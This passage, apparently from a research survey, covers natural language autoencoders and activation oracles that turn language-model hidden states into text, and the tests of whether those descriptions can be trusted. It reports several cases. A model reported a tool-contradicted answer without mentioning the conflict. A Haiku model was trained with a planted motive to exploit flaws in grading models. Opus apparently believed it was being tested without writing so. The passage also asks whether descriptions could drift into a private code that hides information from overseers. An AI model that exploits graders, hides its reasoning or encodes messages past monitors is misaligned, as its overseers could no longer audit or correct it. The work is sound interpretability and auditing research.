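where h is the original state and ĥ the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Suppose the error averages 0.08 over many states, and guessing the average state every time would give 0.40. The descriptions then explain 1 − 0.08 / 0.40 = 80% of the variance. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80%.

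Some descriptions seem to reveal steps that the model never wrote. In one test, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve a sum with a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network affect an output, supported this account.

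### What keeps the descriptions readable

Training rewards these descriptions only for their effect on the reconstructor, so people may misread them, just as they may misread the thoughts the descriptions are supposed to explain. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the code book argument applies to the descriptions too, because every reconstruction score would stay the same if the verbalizer and the reconstructor shared a code.

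Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an initial training stage and a KL penalty to keep the text readable. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden states from the descriptions. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states.

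When the researchers skipped it in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. So rewarding usefulness can raise the score while the text gets worse, at least when training starts from poor text. Even with the good start, writing quality declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce a private code, though they haven't seen one in their runs.

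They looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning. Denamganaï instead gave descriptions to a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with the verbalizer that wrote them. For Qwen2.5 7B, this reconstructor did as well as the original one. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better on some tests, which Denamganaï takes as a sign of private conventions.

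Readable descriptions can still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA started from implausible descriptions. It rebuilt the states nearly as well as a standard NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The starting examples therefore affect both what the descriptions claim and how they are written.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded the verbalizer directly for true claims and penalized it for false ones, using a second model to check the claims against the text. Long training with this reward made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so the researchers used it only for a final 50 steps. This made checkable claims more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. However, the reward covers only claims about the text, not claims about what the model is thinking.

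### Controls that withhold the hidden state

A translator might recover the prompt from the hidden state and answer from the prompt alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from hidden states, and an ordinary Llama given only the text also got 64%. With Ministral, the score was 61% from hidden states and 68% from the text alone. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a translator has read anything beyond the prompt.

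A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the state behind it. The researchers who tested oracles on Qwen3 32B gave the model some problems with all the necessary information and some with a piece missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both cases. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases, and it never identified the missing information.

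NLAs have passed a similar control in a more artificial setting. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to hint at different secret words. The researchers applied an unchanged verbalizer to three such copies of one model while the copies read the same text, and got three different answers. Recovering the prompt can't explain the differences. But training a model to think about one word probably leaves a stronger trace than a model's noticing that a problem lacks a number.

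Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also contain information that a model doesn't report when asked about the text. They asked Qwen3 8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own states than from the text itself. The text did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately from it.

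### Planted facts

A translator can also answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model, Llama, on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target model learned these facts, but a translator that had not seen them got 0% right from the target model's hidden states. The researchers then taught the facts to the translator but not to the target model, and the translator gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact.

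Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did better on a similar test with invented people but real foods and sports. They got about 14% right on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader of the open models. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because a hidden state recorded while the model reads a name need not contain that person's favourite food.

This problem affects one of the best-known NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. It had been trained on invented research about flaws in the models that grade AI answers, and had learned to exploit those flaws. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so it had the planted knowledge too. The result therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge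 was active in the hidden state that the verbalizer described, though an audit only needs to uncover the knowledge.

### Interventions predicted from the translation

If a description is right, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Opus 4.6 read a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that Opus was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into hidden states, and the researchers added the difference to Opus's hidden state. When the added difference was strong enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

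The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting push produced more odd numbers than a random push did. Because the edit did not contain the word "odd", this is better evidence that the description had captured how the model represented its task.

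Such experiments test only the part of a description that the researchers edit, and the rest may still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The team advises reading descriptions for themes and confirming important claims by other means.

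They also changed the model's situation instead of the description, by rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests. With the original questions, descriptions from more than 5% of the transcripts suggested that Opus thought it was being tested in 10 of 16 question sets. In seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it thought so. Rewriting the questions never increased the share of transcripts with such descriptions and often lowered it, as we would expect if the descriptions were accurate.

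### Telling a true account from a false one

Readers need descriptions precise enough to rule out explanations that are nearly right. Denamganaï tested this by writing a short true account of a conversation and several false ones that changed one or two details. A language model then tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description of a hidden state. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched descriptions and 100% is perfect, the model scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When given the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. Replacing the description with an activation oracle's answer raised the score only from 12% to 19%.

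The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation a state came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Denamganaï argues that this is because the training method does not train the verbalizer to rule out similar but false accounts. Andreas and colleagues' criterion would penalize a description that fails to rule them out, because a listener couldn't tell which of several situations it describes, even though the hidden state may distinguish them.

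Another of Denamganaï's tests comes close to testing faithfulness. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and Denamganaï removed a hint from the prompt to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could detect the hint's influence, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3 8B, and their changes to the training barely improved the results. They suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. For the two models in Denamganaï's test, however, the probe result suggests that the information was present in the states but missing from the descriptions.

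Bazzani and Mossing also found that some abilities got worse with longer training, even though reconstruction kept improving. One was naming a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without written steps. This is likely because quoting the surrounding text reconstructs more of the state than naming the method does.

### Looped models and drifted words

No one seems to have published a test of an activation oracle or an NLA on a looped transformer such as Huginn, or on drifted thoughts like o3's. At least one programmer has trained a small oracle on the hidden thoughts of a model trained with CODI, a method related to Coconut. The hardest part was finding suitable training questions.

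Describing every hidden state in a looped model takes a lot of computation. A hundred tokens in Huginn, with 32 loops each, produce 3,200 hidden states at the ends of loops. At 500 tokens per description, an NLA would write 1.6 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging states over neighbouring tokens. This helped to reveal that a long passage was made up, because the sign of fabrication was present throughout, but it made a secret word harder to find. Averaging across loops could similarly hide an intermediate result that exists for only one or two loops.

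Researchers could still run a small test. On a problem such as (9 + 8) × 2, they could find a description that mentions 17, change the number to 18, rebuild a state from each version, and add the difference between the two to Huginn's own state. If Huginn then answered 36 instead of 34, the description would have identified a number that the model used. Because almost any disturbance can change some answers, they would also need to check that a difference taken from an unrelated problem does not have the same effect.

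Drifted words pose a different problem, because a translator that starts as a copy of the drifted model may inherit its vocabulary and also describe a grader as a "scoreboard". Researchers could instead train the translator on a checkpoint from before the drift and apply it to a later one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs lose little reconstruction accuracy on lightly fine-tuned descendants of the model they were trained on. Long reinforcement learning may change a model much more, so researchers would first have to test the old translator on ordinary words whose meaning had stayed the same.
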